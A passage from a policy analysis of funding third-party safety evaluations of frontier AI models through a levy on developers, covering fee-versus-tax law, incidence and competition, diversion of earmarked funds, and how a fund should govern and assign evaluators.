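| US agency using the 1952 law | Possible, if the developer applies for the evaluation | Very unlikely | Unlawful |
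| New Act of Congress | Lawful | Lawful, with clear limits | Probably lawful, but safer in a House bill |
| California | Probably a fee | A fee if shares follow the work reasonably well | A tax, at least in part |
| Britain | Probably a fee | Could be either | A tax |
| European Union | Qualified majority | Probably a qualified majority, with more risk of a challenge | Probably unanimity |

A levy is most likely to count as a fee if each developer pays what it costs to evaluate its own models. The regulator can then show what work each charge covers and what that work cost, and no developer pays for a competitor's evaluation. The argument for calling it a fee is strongest when a developer needs the evaluation to get permission to release a model.

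But this charge raises only $32 million of the $50 million budget because it leaves out repeat evaluations, the reserve and administration. The regulator could add a fair share of administration to each bill, but repeat tests and unscheduled investigations mostly protect the public, so a shared charge is the natural way to pay for them. A legislature could defend that charge as the cost of regulating a small industry whose products create the need for the work.

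The research charge is the hardest to defend as a fee because anyone can benefit from general research, including companies that pay nothing. Basing the levy on compute adds to the problem. Developer C would pay $36 million, more than four times the cost of its own evaluations, and $16 million of that would go to research that may have little to do with its models. A legislature can still make heavy users of compute pay for research, but it should expect to do so openly, through a tax.

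The two-part charge suggested earlier therefore also makes legal sense, with any research money coming from general taxation. The law should set separate charges for each developer's own evaluations and for the shared costs, and state that if a court strikes down one charge, the other remains in force. If Developer C then successfully challenged its $5.4 million share of the $18 million in shared costs, the fund would still have the $32 million it needed for the scheduled evaluations.

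## Who bears the cost, and how a levy could affect competition

A developer that pays a levy may recover some of the money by charging customers more, or by paying staff and suppliers less. The final division of the burden, which economists call the levy's incidence, depends mainly on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price.

Suppose several developers sell AI output at $10 per million tokens (fragments of text), and a legislature imposes a levy of $1 per million tokens on them. Customers buy 1% less for each 1% rise in price, while developers supply 3% less for each 1% fall in the price they keep after the levy. The price then settles at about $10.75, so customers bear 75 cents of the levy and developers bear 25 cents. Sales fall by about 7.5%. If customers instead bought 3% less and developers supplied 1% less, the price would rise only to $10.25 and developers would bear 75 cents.

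This arithmetic assumes many competing sellers. With only a handful of frontier developers, the price could rise by more or less than calculated, depending on how strongly they compete.

### How the type of charge affects behaviour

A charge that rises with use pushes up prices because the developer owes more on every extra sale. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn that a tax on buying access to outside models could encourage companies to develop their own, which small companies can rarely afford. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would tax AI output only when people buy it for their own consumption, since taxing business use also distorts how companies make other products.

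A developer pays a charge on training compute before the model has any customers. The charge doesn't rise as the model answers more questions, so the developer has little immediate reason to raise its price, but it does have a reason to train less. Korinek and Lockwood classify compute taxes as taxes on capital and expect them to discourage investment in AI infrastructure. Customers may still be worse off later if they have fewer or weaker models to choose from.

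A compute charge also rewards efficiency. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours taxing tokens, gives the example of a developer that halves its compute tax by using half the computation to produce the same output. If a levy split a fixed budget among developers in proportion to their compute, that developer's rivals would then pay more, even though the developer's model might need just as much testing as before.

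A levy set as a fixed yearly sum mainly affects which developers are in the market. It does not change the most profitable price or the best size for the next training run. If the levy is $5 million, a developer that expects $3 million in profit before paying it will leave or never enter, while one that expects $300 million will carry on as before.

A pro rata levy on revenue acts like a very small charge on use. In the earlier four-developer example, with a $50 million budget split in proportion to AI revenue, another $1 billion in sales would add about $450,000 to Developer D's bill but only $270,000 to Alphabet's. Alphabet already pays 45% of the budget, so less of the cost remains to shift onto it as it grows. A small developer therefore pays slightly more for the same growth in sales, though even D would owe less than five cents on an extra $100 of sales.

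### A small charge on a very large industry

OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of about $105 billion a year in August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If these two companies paid for all of a $50 million fund, it would cost them 0.05% of that revenue. If they passed the whole cost on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by about one cent. A $500 million fund would add about ten cents.

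Ordinary competition moves prices far more than a levy of this size would. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but price reductions and discounts reduced it by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That reduction is 12 times the yearly cost of the example fund. Customers would probably not notice the levy, whoever ultimately bore it.

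Capital spending is larger still. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A $50 million fund would equal 0.006% of that amount, and a $500 million fund 0.06%.

The same money would make a big difference to a public body. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at least $55 million in the 2026 financial year for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI.

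Differences in accounting could still make a revenue levy unfair to some companies. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and count the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. A collector that accepted each company's own method would give OpenAI an advantage, so the law should set one rule for sales through partners.

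### Charges meant to slow or redistribute AI development

Much of the debate about taxing AI concerns charges with larger aims than paying for evaluation. Faivre and Cen distinguish three purposes: discouraging harmful activity, redistributing costs and gains, and paying for oversight. A tax meant to discourage an activity should be set to roughly match the harm that each extra unit does to others, whereas a charge for oversight need only raise enough to pay for the work.

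If a training run costs $2 billion, a $15 million evaluation bill would add less than 1% to that cost, which is unlikely to change the developer's plans. A 20% tax on the run would add $400 million and might well make the developer train a smaller model. Evidence that heavy taxes reduce investment is therefore a poor guide to how an evaluation levy would affect it.

Korinek and Lockwood's analysis needs to be read with the same care. They ask how governments could raise general revenue if AI replaced most human labour, and they leave aside taxes meant to steer AI development. Korinek also serves unpaid on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though according to the paper's Brookings page, Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

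One of their general points does apply to a small levy. A tax on economic rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to go ahead, does not discourage the investment. The owners of a developer that earns rents can therefore absorb the levy without changing what they build. But high profits may only be compensation for the risk of failure, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so some developers may have no rents to absorb the levy.

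Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* criticises using a compute tax to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on the grounds that the case for it relies on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. An evaluation levy doesn't depend on such predictions, because the models it would pay to test already exist or are in training.

If a single compute tax were meant both to reduce training and to fund evaluation, reducing training would also shrink the evaluation fund.

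### Would a levy protect large developers?

American drug regulation shows how fees can favour established firms. In 2012, makers of generic drugs (cheaper copies of medicines that have lost patent protection) agreed to pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about $300 million a year for five years. In return, the FDA promised faster decisions. In *The generic drug user fee amendments*, Berndt, Conti and Murphy (2018) conclude that the fees created barriers to entry and gave existing manufacturers an advantage from their size.

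Part of the money raised under the Generic Drug User Fee Act came from a yearly fee on each factory. If the fee was $200,000, a factory making 100 products paid $2,000 per product, while a factory making one product paid the full $200,000 for it. *Economic Impacts of the Generic Drug User Fee Act Fee Structure* (2017) reports that the ten largest companies held nearly half of all approved generic applications but paid about 14% of the factory fees. Companies also started paying for a factory when they filed an application, before they had an approved drug to sell.

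The numbers of factories making active ingredients and finished drugs each fell by 10–11% between 2013 and 2017, according to Berndt and colleagues. The fees may have contributed, but there was no comparison group of similar factories that did not pay, and Berndt and colleagues say other forces were also changing the industry. The FDA disputed the trade association's account of a shrinking industry, pointing to new firms winning approvals (Pink Sheet's *Generic User Fee 'Relief' For Small Firms Would Mean Bigger Bills*).

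New manufacturers also benefited somewhat from the fees. When the programme began, 2,866 generic applications were waiting for a decision, and by the end of 2015 the FDA had given a first response to 84% of them. A small company with no other product to sell may benefit most from a shorter wait. A well-funded AI evaluator could likewise help a new developer release its model sooner.

A company with fewer than 500 employees, counting those of its affiliates, can have the fee waived on its first application for a new brand-name drug. That fee was about $4.3 million in the 2025 financial year. The original generic-drug fee scheme had no such waiver, and the FDA was likely to oppose one because other firms would pay more and the scheme would be harder to administer, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic User Fees Might Get Brand-Style Exemptions*.

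Congress changed the fees for generic drug makers in 2017, partly to reduce barriers to entry. A company with five or fewer approved generics now pays a tenth of the full yearly programme fee, and a new factory owes nothing until the FDA approves a drug that lists it.

The claim that an AI levy protects large firms is strongest when charges are equal or fixed. An $8 million bill for four evaluations would take 8% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales, but about 0.01% of Anthropic's if its third-quarter sales continued for a year. The existing developer-pays model has the same drawback, because evaluators charge for the work regardless of the client's size. A pool funded in proportion to revenue would make it easier for new firms to enter the market than compulsory audits that each developer buys for itself would.

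The two-part charge recommended earlier loses some of this advantage, since each developer pays for its own scheduled evaluations. Waiving the charge for a new developer's first year would restore it. Four established developers would then cover another $8 million, or $2 million each on average. The law should count affiliates when deciding who qualifies for the waiver, as the drug waiver does.

### Staying just below the threshold

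Firms sometimes limit their growth to avoid regulation. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many French firms with just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin to apply. Faivre and Cen expect AI companies to relabel or redesign their systems for similar reasons, though they argue this rather than measure it.

Suppose a developer owes an $8 million levy once its revenue reaches $500 million, and it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns. It would need another $40 million in sales to cover the levy, so it would be better off just below the threshold than anywhere between $500 million and $540 million. But a fast-growing company would not stay in that range for long. You and Bye report that OpenAI's revenue rate tripled in the year to August 2026. At that pace, a developer would grow from $500 million to $540 million in less than a month.

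Developers can easily avoid a compute threshold, because they choose the size of a training run in advance and can stop at 99% of the limit. The levy is probably a minor reason to do so, since a developer below the threshold may also escape audits, reporting duties and the need for approval before release, which could cost it more than its share of the fund.

Faivre and Cen point out that many companies further train an existing model to suit their own products, and that a levy on every training run could discourage this useful work. A high threshold would exempt these companies, but some developers near it would act strategically to avoid paying.

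### Moving training or withholding models

Faivre and Cen consider relocation a serious risk for taxes tied to location, such as a charge on local data centres, but they do not estimate how much activity would move. If a levy applies to any developer that does business in a market, a developer can avoid it only by giving up its customers there.

Few developers would abandon a large market over a few million dollars. The technology companies that challenged the EU's supervisory fee in court still paid their 2025 bills on time. Uncertainty about rules seems to matter more than fees. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next image-and-text model in the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable.

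A levy is more likely to drive developers out of small markets. If a country demanded $8 million for its own set of evaluations and a developer earned only $5 million a year there, it would make sense for the developer to leave. A developer could also avoid a charge on each public release by keeping a powerful model for its own staff. Charging for internal models as well would remove that incentive.

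### Competing for the firms that pay

A levy can also weaken oversight if the payer can choose which regulator gets its money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could choose a national, state or savings-bank charter, each with a different supervisor. Two federal agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), got most of their funding from fees on the banks they supervised, so either agency lost income when a large bank switched to a charter with another supervisor.

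Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched from the Comptroller to the OTS in March 2007. Its executives later told The Washington Post that the OTS had presented itself as the less antagonistic regulator. Another lender, Washington Mutual, supplied 12–15% of the OTS's revenue. A Senate investigation found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there over five years but the agency had failed to make the bank correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, and Congress abolished the OTS two years later.

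These cases suggest that fees encouraged leniency, but the mortgage crisis also ruined banks under other supervisors. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) had a better test because they could compare how state and federal examiners treated the same state-chartered banks, which the two inspected in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners, whose agencies did not charge for these inspections, downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. However, the researchers attributed the states' leniency mainly to concern for local economies and partly to fewer resources, and found no support for self-interest as the cause.

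In the four-developer example, Alphabet would supply 45% of a fund based on AI revenue, a much larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to the OTS. But Washington Mutual had power over the OTS because it could take its fees elsewhere. An AI developer would gain similar power if it could meet its legal duty by joining any of several state funds that each needed its money.

Accepting test results from other jurisdictions would spare developers from paying twice, but it could also let them have their models tested by the most lenient fund and use the results everywhere else. Governments could prevent this by deciding together which fund evaluates each model and by accepting results only from funds that meet a common standard.

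## Keeping the money for its purpose

A levy can collect every dollar developers owe and still pay for few evaluations. Governments have moved earmarked money into general spending, used it to replace existing funding, left it unspent, and stretched its purpose to cover other work.

These losses add up. Suppose developers pay $50 million a year into an evaluation fund. The government takes the $5 million reserve to help balance its budget, cuts its own spending on AI testing by $10 million, caps the fund's spending in a way that leaves $8 million unspent, and uses $4 million for other agencies' AI projects. Only $23 million of the developers' $50 million then pays for additional evaluation.

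### Transfers and widening purposes

Americans pay a small fee on their phone bills for the 911 emergency-call system. According to the FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024), states and other jurisdictions collected $4.03 billion in 2023, and Nevada, New Jersey and New York diverted $215.7 million of it, or 5.35%, to other uses. Some of the diverted money paid for other public safety programmes, but New Jersey and New York also spent some outside public safety or did not specify the use. The diverted share was higher in 2017, at 9.7%, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Issues Annual Report on State 911 Fees* (2018), but the dollar amount was lower in 2018 than in 2023, at $197.9 million (FCC (2019)).

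New York's treatment of insurers is more worrying for AI developers, because the Department of Financial Services, which bills insurers, will bill developers too. Insurers pay pro rata shares of the department's expenses and normally get back any overpayment. In February 2009, legislators set the total charged to insurers that year at the amount they had authorised the department to spend, even if it spent less, and let the state keep some of the difference. The New York Appellate Division, Third Department's *New York Ins. Assn., Inc. v State of New York* (2016) describes six such laws, which moved over $89 million into the state's general fund.

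Legislators had also begun to put other agencies' programmes into the department's budget, so that insurers paid for them. An association of the insurers who were paying complained that more than $317 million of a $455 million assessment went to other agencies (ProgramBusiness' *Groups Criticize N.Y. Department for Shifting Insurer Assessments to Other State Departments*). Another insurers' association put the total at $1.8 billion over five years and said that the recipients included the prisons and health departments (Insurance Journal (2015)).

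The insurers sued and lost. State employees explained in sworn statements how each programme served the department's regulatory purposes, and the court found this evidence sufficient. It also allowed the transfers because legislators had changed the law before the end of each financial year, when insurers' right to a refund would have become fixed.

The insurers' assessment law still covers any expenses that the department could charge in 2009–10, according to the New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022). A temporary expansion of chargeable expenses can therefore become permanent.

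### Replacement and unspent money

Britain's apprenticeship levy shows how levy money can replace existing funding. Since April 2017, employers have paid 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million. The Institute for Fiscal Studies calculated in 2017 that the levy would raise £2.8 billion in 2019–20, while annual spending on apprenticeships in England would be only about £640 million higher than before the levy. Most of the money would replace existing funding or go elsewhere.

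The gap has persisted. In 2024–25 the levy raised roughly £4.1 billion, while England's apprenticeship budget was about £2.7 billion. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland received part of the difference, but the Treasury kept several hundred million pounds. This broke no rule, because the levy is legally an ordinary tax and ministers set the apprenticeship budget separately.

The US Patent and Trademark Office is funded by fees from applicants, but Congress limits how much it may spend. In the 2011 financial year it collected about $209 million more than that limit and could not use the excess, although nearly 670,000 patent applications were waiting for an examiner.

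The Nuclear Waste Fund is a far larger example. From 1983, nuclear power companies paid into it so that the federal government would build a permanent store for their used fuel. The government never opened one. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* reports a balance of about $51.4 billion in September 2025. The fund earned $1.9 billion that year, mostly in interest, while the programme spent $22 million, some of it from general taxation.

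The Department of Energy cannot spend the balance without Congress's approval. Its *Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2025) records appropriations of $12.04 million in each of 2024 and 2025 and a request for the same amount for 2026, largely to keep the abandoned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada safe. Politics is the main obstacle to a storage site, since Nevada has fought the project for decades, and more spending authority alone would not have produced one. Taxpayers have paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages because the government did not collect the companies' waste.

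### How well the protections have held

**A separate legal entity** keeps the money out of the government's accounts. Meta set one up for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Kalkar and colleagues describe an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million and holds the contracts with board members. Meta can't take back what it has paid in, but the board depends on the company for further payments. A levy would fix that weakness. A separate entity also doesn't fully separate the money from government, since federal budget officials apply automatic spending restrictions even to the PCAOB, a private body outside the federal budget.

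**Standing authority to spend** would have protected the patent office from its cap, but it can still fail if politicians turn against an agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws money from the Federal Reserve without yearly approval. In 2025, Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half, and the bureau's acting director requested no money for one quarter. An AI fund would therefore need a duty to commission evaluations as well as the power to pay for them.

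**A reserve** lets work continue when income stops. The patent office used money from earlier fees to stay open during the federal shutdown of October 2025. But a large balance attracts budget officials, as New York's insurers found. Kalkar and colleagues would protect the reserve by releasing money only after a documented trigger, such as an incident or evidence that an evaluation needs repeating. Neither the companies that paid nor the original evaluator could veto the work.

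Congress gave the patent office a different kind of reserve in 2011. Fees above the office's spending limit now go into an account that only the office can use, once Congress releases the money. This keeps the fees from being spent elsewhere, but the office may still have to wait for them. In 2013, automatic budget cuts withheld about $148 million of the office's fees.

**Published accounts** show losses but do not prevent them. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund's Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025) reports that the accounting firm KPMG gave the fund a clean audit opinion for 2025 but found weak controls over who could use the fund's financial systems. A clean opinion means that the accounts are fair, but the auditors did not judge whether $51 billion should be sitting unspent. An AI fund should therefore also publish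 how many evaluations it planned, started and finished.

**A rule for surpluses** reduces the temptation to overcharge. New York's insurers had one, and it worked until legislators overrode it. But returning unspent money to developers gives them a small reason to delay evaluations. The fund could remove that reason by denying the credit to any developer that delayed its own evaluation.

**Penalties for diversion** have a mixed record. Federal law can deny 911 grants to states that divert 911 fees, and West Virginia got none of the $109.25 million available nationally in 2019, according to NGA 911's *Where Your 911 Fees Actually Go* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells emergency-call technology. That same year, an FCC commissioner urged the governors of Rhode Island, New York and New Jersey to stop diverting fees, according to the Empire Center's *The 411 on New York's 911 Skim*.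 In 2023, the FCC no longer listed West Virginia or Rhode Island as diverters, but New York and New Jersey were still diverting fees.

The grant programme was probably too small to deter states from diverting fees, as it was worth little more than half of what five states diverted in 2018. Withholding the grant also punishes emergency call centres for what a state's budget officials did. An AI law should make the government repay any money it takes from the fund, with interest.

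Any penalty also needs a definition of diversion that the offender cannot change. Federal law once defined diversion as spending a state's 911 fees on anything other than the purpose the state had specified, so a state could comply by broadening that purpose. In 2020, Congress told the FCC to define acceptable uses, and the FCC's rules now limit them to supporting 911 services and running call centres.

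None of these protections stops levy money from replacing tax money. American law partly prevents this for drug fees by letting the FDA collect them from makers of brand-name drugs only if the tax money supporting its drug reviews stays above a 1997 baseline, adjusted for inflation. Congress has kept to the baseline, but fees have grown so much faster than tax funding that they now supply most of the human drug programme's budget. A similar rule for AI would also let a Congress that disliked evaluation end the levy by cutting the tax money.

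### What strong protection costs

Yearly appropriations let elected legislators decide whether AI testing deserves money more than other uses, such as hospitals, and punish an administrator that wastes it. A fund with guaranteed income receives much less of this scrutiny and may keep collecting money when its purpose no longer exists.

When the government abandoned the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository in 2010, nuclear power companies were paying about $750 million a year into the Nuclear Waste Fund and passing the cost on to their customers. They kept paying for four more years, with no plan for a repository, until a federal court ordered the Department of Energy to propose cutting the fee to zero. Congress had protected the money well enough for a large balance to build up, but hadn't said when the fee should end.

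An AI fund could outlive its purpose in a less obvious way. Developers might change how they build models while the administrator kept commissioning tests designed for older ones, because its income did not depend on whether anyone found the tests useful.

An expiry date would force a review. Congress must renew the main drug fees every five years, but drug companies negotiate the terms before each renewal, which gives them regular influence over their regulator. A gentler option is for legislators to vote on the AI fund's budget every year, with last year's budget staying in force if they do nothing. They could still cut the fund, but they would have to do so openly, and a deadlock over another issue would not stop evaluations.

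### Adding protection to New York's clause

Section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, shares the phrase "operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs" with the insurers' law, but has no equivalent rule for crediting or refunding overpayments.

The insurers' case suggests that legislators could add the attorney general's AI unit, or a general AI programme, to the department's budget and bill developers for it. Officials would probably need to explain how the work served the department's purposes under the AI law, but that would not be difficult. A developer that objected would have to sue quickly. The insurers had only four months to contest how the department had calculated each bill, and when they sued, only one quarterly bill was still within that limit.

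To make sure the money reached evaluators, a drafter would first need to require evaluations, which the present law does not, and then add something like this:

> An AI Evaluation Corporation shall bill large frontier developers and hold the money in its own name. Each year it shall commit at least 80% of its levies to evaluators it selects, and spend no more than 10% on administration. It may keep a reserve of up to six months' spending for repeat evaluations and investigations, and shall credit anything above that to developers' next bills. It shall publish audited accounts and the cost of every evaluation. The state may not transfer this money or use it to pay any other agency's costs, and shall repay with interest anything it takes.

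The percentages match the earlier $50 million budget. Money that developers paid directly to a separate corporation would be harder for legislators to take than money in the state treasury. New York's constitution forbids spending from the treasury without an appropriation, and the insurers' money was already in a special account there when legislators took it.

Even this clause could not bind a later legislature. The laws that took the insurers' money applied "notwithstanding any law to the contrary", and a future budget bill could use the same words. A constitutional amendment would be stronger, and Illinois voters approved one in 2016 to protect transport money. New York would need votes in two successive legislatures and then a referendum, which is a lot of effort to protect a levy on perhaps six companies.

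A federal drafter would start from the registration fee in the July text of the FRONTIER Act and have to change more of it. The fee's purpose would need to include evaluations as well as registration. The money would need its own Treasury account, like the one in the Great American AI Act draft, with authority to spend it without yearly approval and an exemption from automatic budget cuts. The law should also require the government to maintain the $15 million it already provides for CAISI. Otherwise Congress could withdraw that money once the levy began, and a $50 million fund would add only $35 million.

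Developers and evaluators could watch for these warning signs:

- The total bill follows what the agency is allowed to spend, even when it spends less.
- The agency's tax-funded budget for testing falls in the year the levy begins.
- Other agencies appear in the accounts. New York's proposed 2025–26 budget for the department still passed $227,000 to the Office of the Inspector General, according to figures published by PEF, a state employees' union.
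- The balance exceeds a year's spending while models go untested.
- A budget bill names the fund and overrides "any law to the contrary".
- The annual report gives the amount collected but not the number of evaluations completed.

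## Governing the fund and assigning evaluators

Kalkar and three colleagues offer the most detailed plan for deciding who tests which model. They divide the work so that nobody who pays for an evaluation, or hopes to earn money from one, controls the fund. All four belong to organisations that do evaluation work, and two of them run a project that develops shared testing methods. The fund would give grants for that kind of work, so some of its money might go to people like them.

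### Separating approval from payment

Under the plan, a designation body approves evaluators for particular kinds of work and inspects what they produce. A fund administrator collects the money, assigns evaluators and pays them. Neither developers nor evaluators may help govern the administrator. A publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees, and outside auditors check its accounts every year.

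This division prevents some abuses. An administrator that also approved evaluators could save money by approving cheap ones, and a designation body that also awarded contracts might hesitate to remove an evaluator it had just hired. But the division is incomplete. Kalkar and colleagues would house the administrator inside the designation body for efficiency, though the administrator would have its own governors. A government that filled the designation body's top posts with allies could then pressure both. Two legally separate bodies would be safer but cost more.

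The administrator would keep five accounts. The last column shows how the earlier $50 million budget would fit into them.

| Account | What it pays for | Earlier budget |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Scheduled evaluations | $32m |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incident investigations, retests after a fix | $13m |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Open grants for training, reusable tests and better access | Nothing |
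| Public reporting | Publishing findings across many evaluations | Nothing |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, audits, appeals | $5m |

Adding $4 million in grants for methods and new entrants, and $1 million for reporting, would raise the levy by a tenth. The grants would probably be worth the cost, because a shortage of evaluators weakens almost every other part of the plan.

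An allocation committee oversees the assignments. Its members serve fixed terms, declare any conflict of interest and stand aside when they have one. Developers and evaluators may give technical advice on a call for bids but have no vote.

Each evaluator bids by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it needs. The committee rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure before it compares prices. If several good bids remain, it can choose between them by rotation or competition, and it considers how well each evaluator's past work fared in the designation body's inspections.

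An evaluator receives one payment from the administrator after it finishes collecting data, another after it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and the last after it submits its final assessment. An evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator does not see the findings, so it cannot reward or punish an evaluator for them.

Kalkar and colleagues also make payment depend on whether the evaluator followed its plan, which is hard to judge without reading the work. The designation body receives the full report, so it could confirm this for the administrator. It should allow sensible changes to the plan, because otherwise an evaluator that noticed something alarming midway would have a financial reason to ignore it and continue with its planned tests.

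A developer may object to an evaluator only over a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification. In a small field, even this limited right can let the developer in effect choose its evaluator, for example by getting two excluded when only three can do the work.

Conflicts of interest will be common among evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. If any past work with a developer counted as a conflict, many of the most experienced evaluators would soon be ineligible. It would be better to exclude people with a financial stake, and to try removing a conflicted scientist from a team before replacing the whole organisation.

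### Assigning work when few are qualified

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time evaluating the safety of frontier AI, mostly in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI models, had 15 to 20.

The $50 million budget pays for 20 evaluations a year, including repeats. Each one takes 12 specialists three months, for a total of 60 person-years of work. Even by the highest of those estimates, METR and Apollo had only 70 staff between them, and not all of them would have been evaluators.

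The method of assignment matters because evaluators differ in quality. Suppose three evaluators are approved to look for a particular dangerous flaw. If the flaw is there, the best finds it 90% of the time, the second 80% and the third 50%. All three raise equally few false alarms.

| Method | Chance of finding the flaw | Main problem when few are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses from an approved list | 50% if it picks the weakest | One lenient evaluator can win most of the work |
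| Competitive tender | 50% if the weakest is cheapest, 90% if quality decides | A sole bidder can name its price |
| Random draw | 73% on average | The draw may pick someone with the wrong expertise, or no spare staff |
| Rotation | 73% on average | The developer knows who is next and can time a release to suit |
| Regulator chooses | 90% if it knows who is best | The best evaluator has too little time, and the regulator may have favourites |

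Random assignment worked well in Gujarat, where many auditors could take the same readings. With AI, the committee would have to limit the draw to evaluators competent in the danger at issue, which might leave only one or two. Koivula and Tlaie want to rotate evaluators after a set period so that none grows dependent on a single developer. But if only two evaluators are qualified, they would alternate, and each would know it would soon return to the same developer.

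The most practical method is probably a mixture, in which the committee shortlists evaluators by expertise and spare capacity, chooses from the shortlist by lot, and limits how many times in a row an evaluator can test the same developer. The committee could also divide a large job among specialists, with one organisation answerable for the whole, as Kalkar and colleagues allow. That would let a small group with expertise only in biological weapons take part, though there may be only one such group.

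When only one evaluator is qualified, all five methods give the same result. The committee should then spend money on checking the evaluator's work instead of on the selection process, for example by paying a second organisation to reread the evidence or asking a government institute to repeat the most important test.

### One evaluation, from notice to publication

In this example of how the parts fit together, the plan is law in 2028 and Developer C, the invented specialist from the levy examples, is about to finish a new model. The steps follow Kalkar and colleagues, except that the committee draws lots between equally good bids and a regulator must approve the release. The dates and sums are invented.

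| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Developer C tells the administrator about the model, which it hopes to release on 15 May |
| 14 January | The committee sends a confidential call for plans to three evaluators approved for cybersecurity tests |
| 28 January | All three bid. The committee rejects one for poor security and draws lots between the others. The winner's price is $2 million |
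| 4 February | Developer C objects that the winner's lead scientist owns shares in a rival. An arbitrator removes the scientist but keeps the evaluator |
| 14 February | The designation body approves the access that the plan requires, and testing begins |
| 13 March | The evaluator asks for records of how the developer trained the model to refuse hacking requests. The developer offers a summary |
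| 20 March | The arbitrator orders the developer to show the records on a secure computer at its own office |
| 13 April | Data collection ends, and the administrator pays $800,000 |
| 28 April | The evaluator delivers its evidence and receives $600,000 |
| 12 May | The full report goes to the developer and the designation body, and the evaluator receives the last $600,000. It found two ways around the model's safeguards |
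| 26 May | Developer C fixes one weakness and disputes that the other is real |
| 16 June | The evaluator confirms the fix. A second evaluator, paid from the reserve, upholds the disputed finding |
| 23 June | The regulator allows release with limits on who can use the model for security work. The evaluator's public statement appears |

The process takes five and a half months, and the model comes out almost six weeks late. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers average about two months between releases, so Developer C might have two newer models ready by then. Choosing an evaluator for a year at a time would save most of the five weeks between notice and testing, but a drawback would be a closer relationship between the two organisations. Testing could also be shorter for a model that differs little from the last one.

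The dispute over records takes a week. A developer will fight such requests less hard if it needs the report before it can release the model, because delay then hurts it. Otherwise, it gains by stalling until the model is already in use. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not get a pass by withholding records. This protection is useful, but only if someone acts on the report.

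With payment in stages, the evaluator will have paid two months' wages, about $800,000, by mid-April without receiving anything. An organisation the size of Apollo might struggle to do that for several evaluations a year, so the administrator should pay part of the price in advance.

Under the plan, the public statement gives the conditions of the test, the overall result and its limitations. Unresolved disputes appear only in the full record, which is not public. The public statement should mention them too, at least in general terms, or readers could mistake a contested result for a settled one.

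### Three bodies that separate money from control

The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, funds research into how air pollution affects health. It began in 1980, after the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chief executives of car companies discussed how to produce science that both sides could trust. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reports that the EPA and 24 vehicle and engine makers were sharing the institute's costs.

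The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes how the institute limits its sponsors' influence. The sponsors approve board members, who may not be affiliated with them. The board appoints the scientific committees without consulting the sponsors, according to the institute's slides. Sponsors can suggest topics, but one committee sets priorities and selects studies through open competition, and a different committee reviews the results. Outside auditors check studies that regulators are likely to rely on. The institute publishes every study, whatever the result, with a commentary by the review committee.

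This arrangement survived a hard test that began in the 1990s, when industry groups disputed two large American studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute commissioned a team led by Daniel Krewski to reanalyze the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. Car makers kept funding the institute afterwards.

An AI fund should copy the institute's use of separate committees to choose evaluators and review their work, because people who chose an evaluator may be reluctant to admit that it did poor work. The fund should be more careful than the institute about giving sponsors a say over the board. The institute studies pollutants that many companies emit, while an AI evaluation can delay one developer's product, so a developer has a stronger reason to block a director it expects to be strict. The institute's sponsors also decide every five years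 whether to renew their support, an uncertainty that a levy would remove.

Meta's Oversight Board shows how a company can hand over money and still keep influence. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) made the trust behind the board responsible for running its payroll, reviewing its budget, and formally appointing and removing its members. Meta cannot dismiss a member itself, because the trustees must consent before a member's contract ends.

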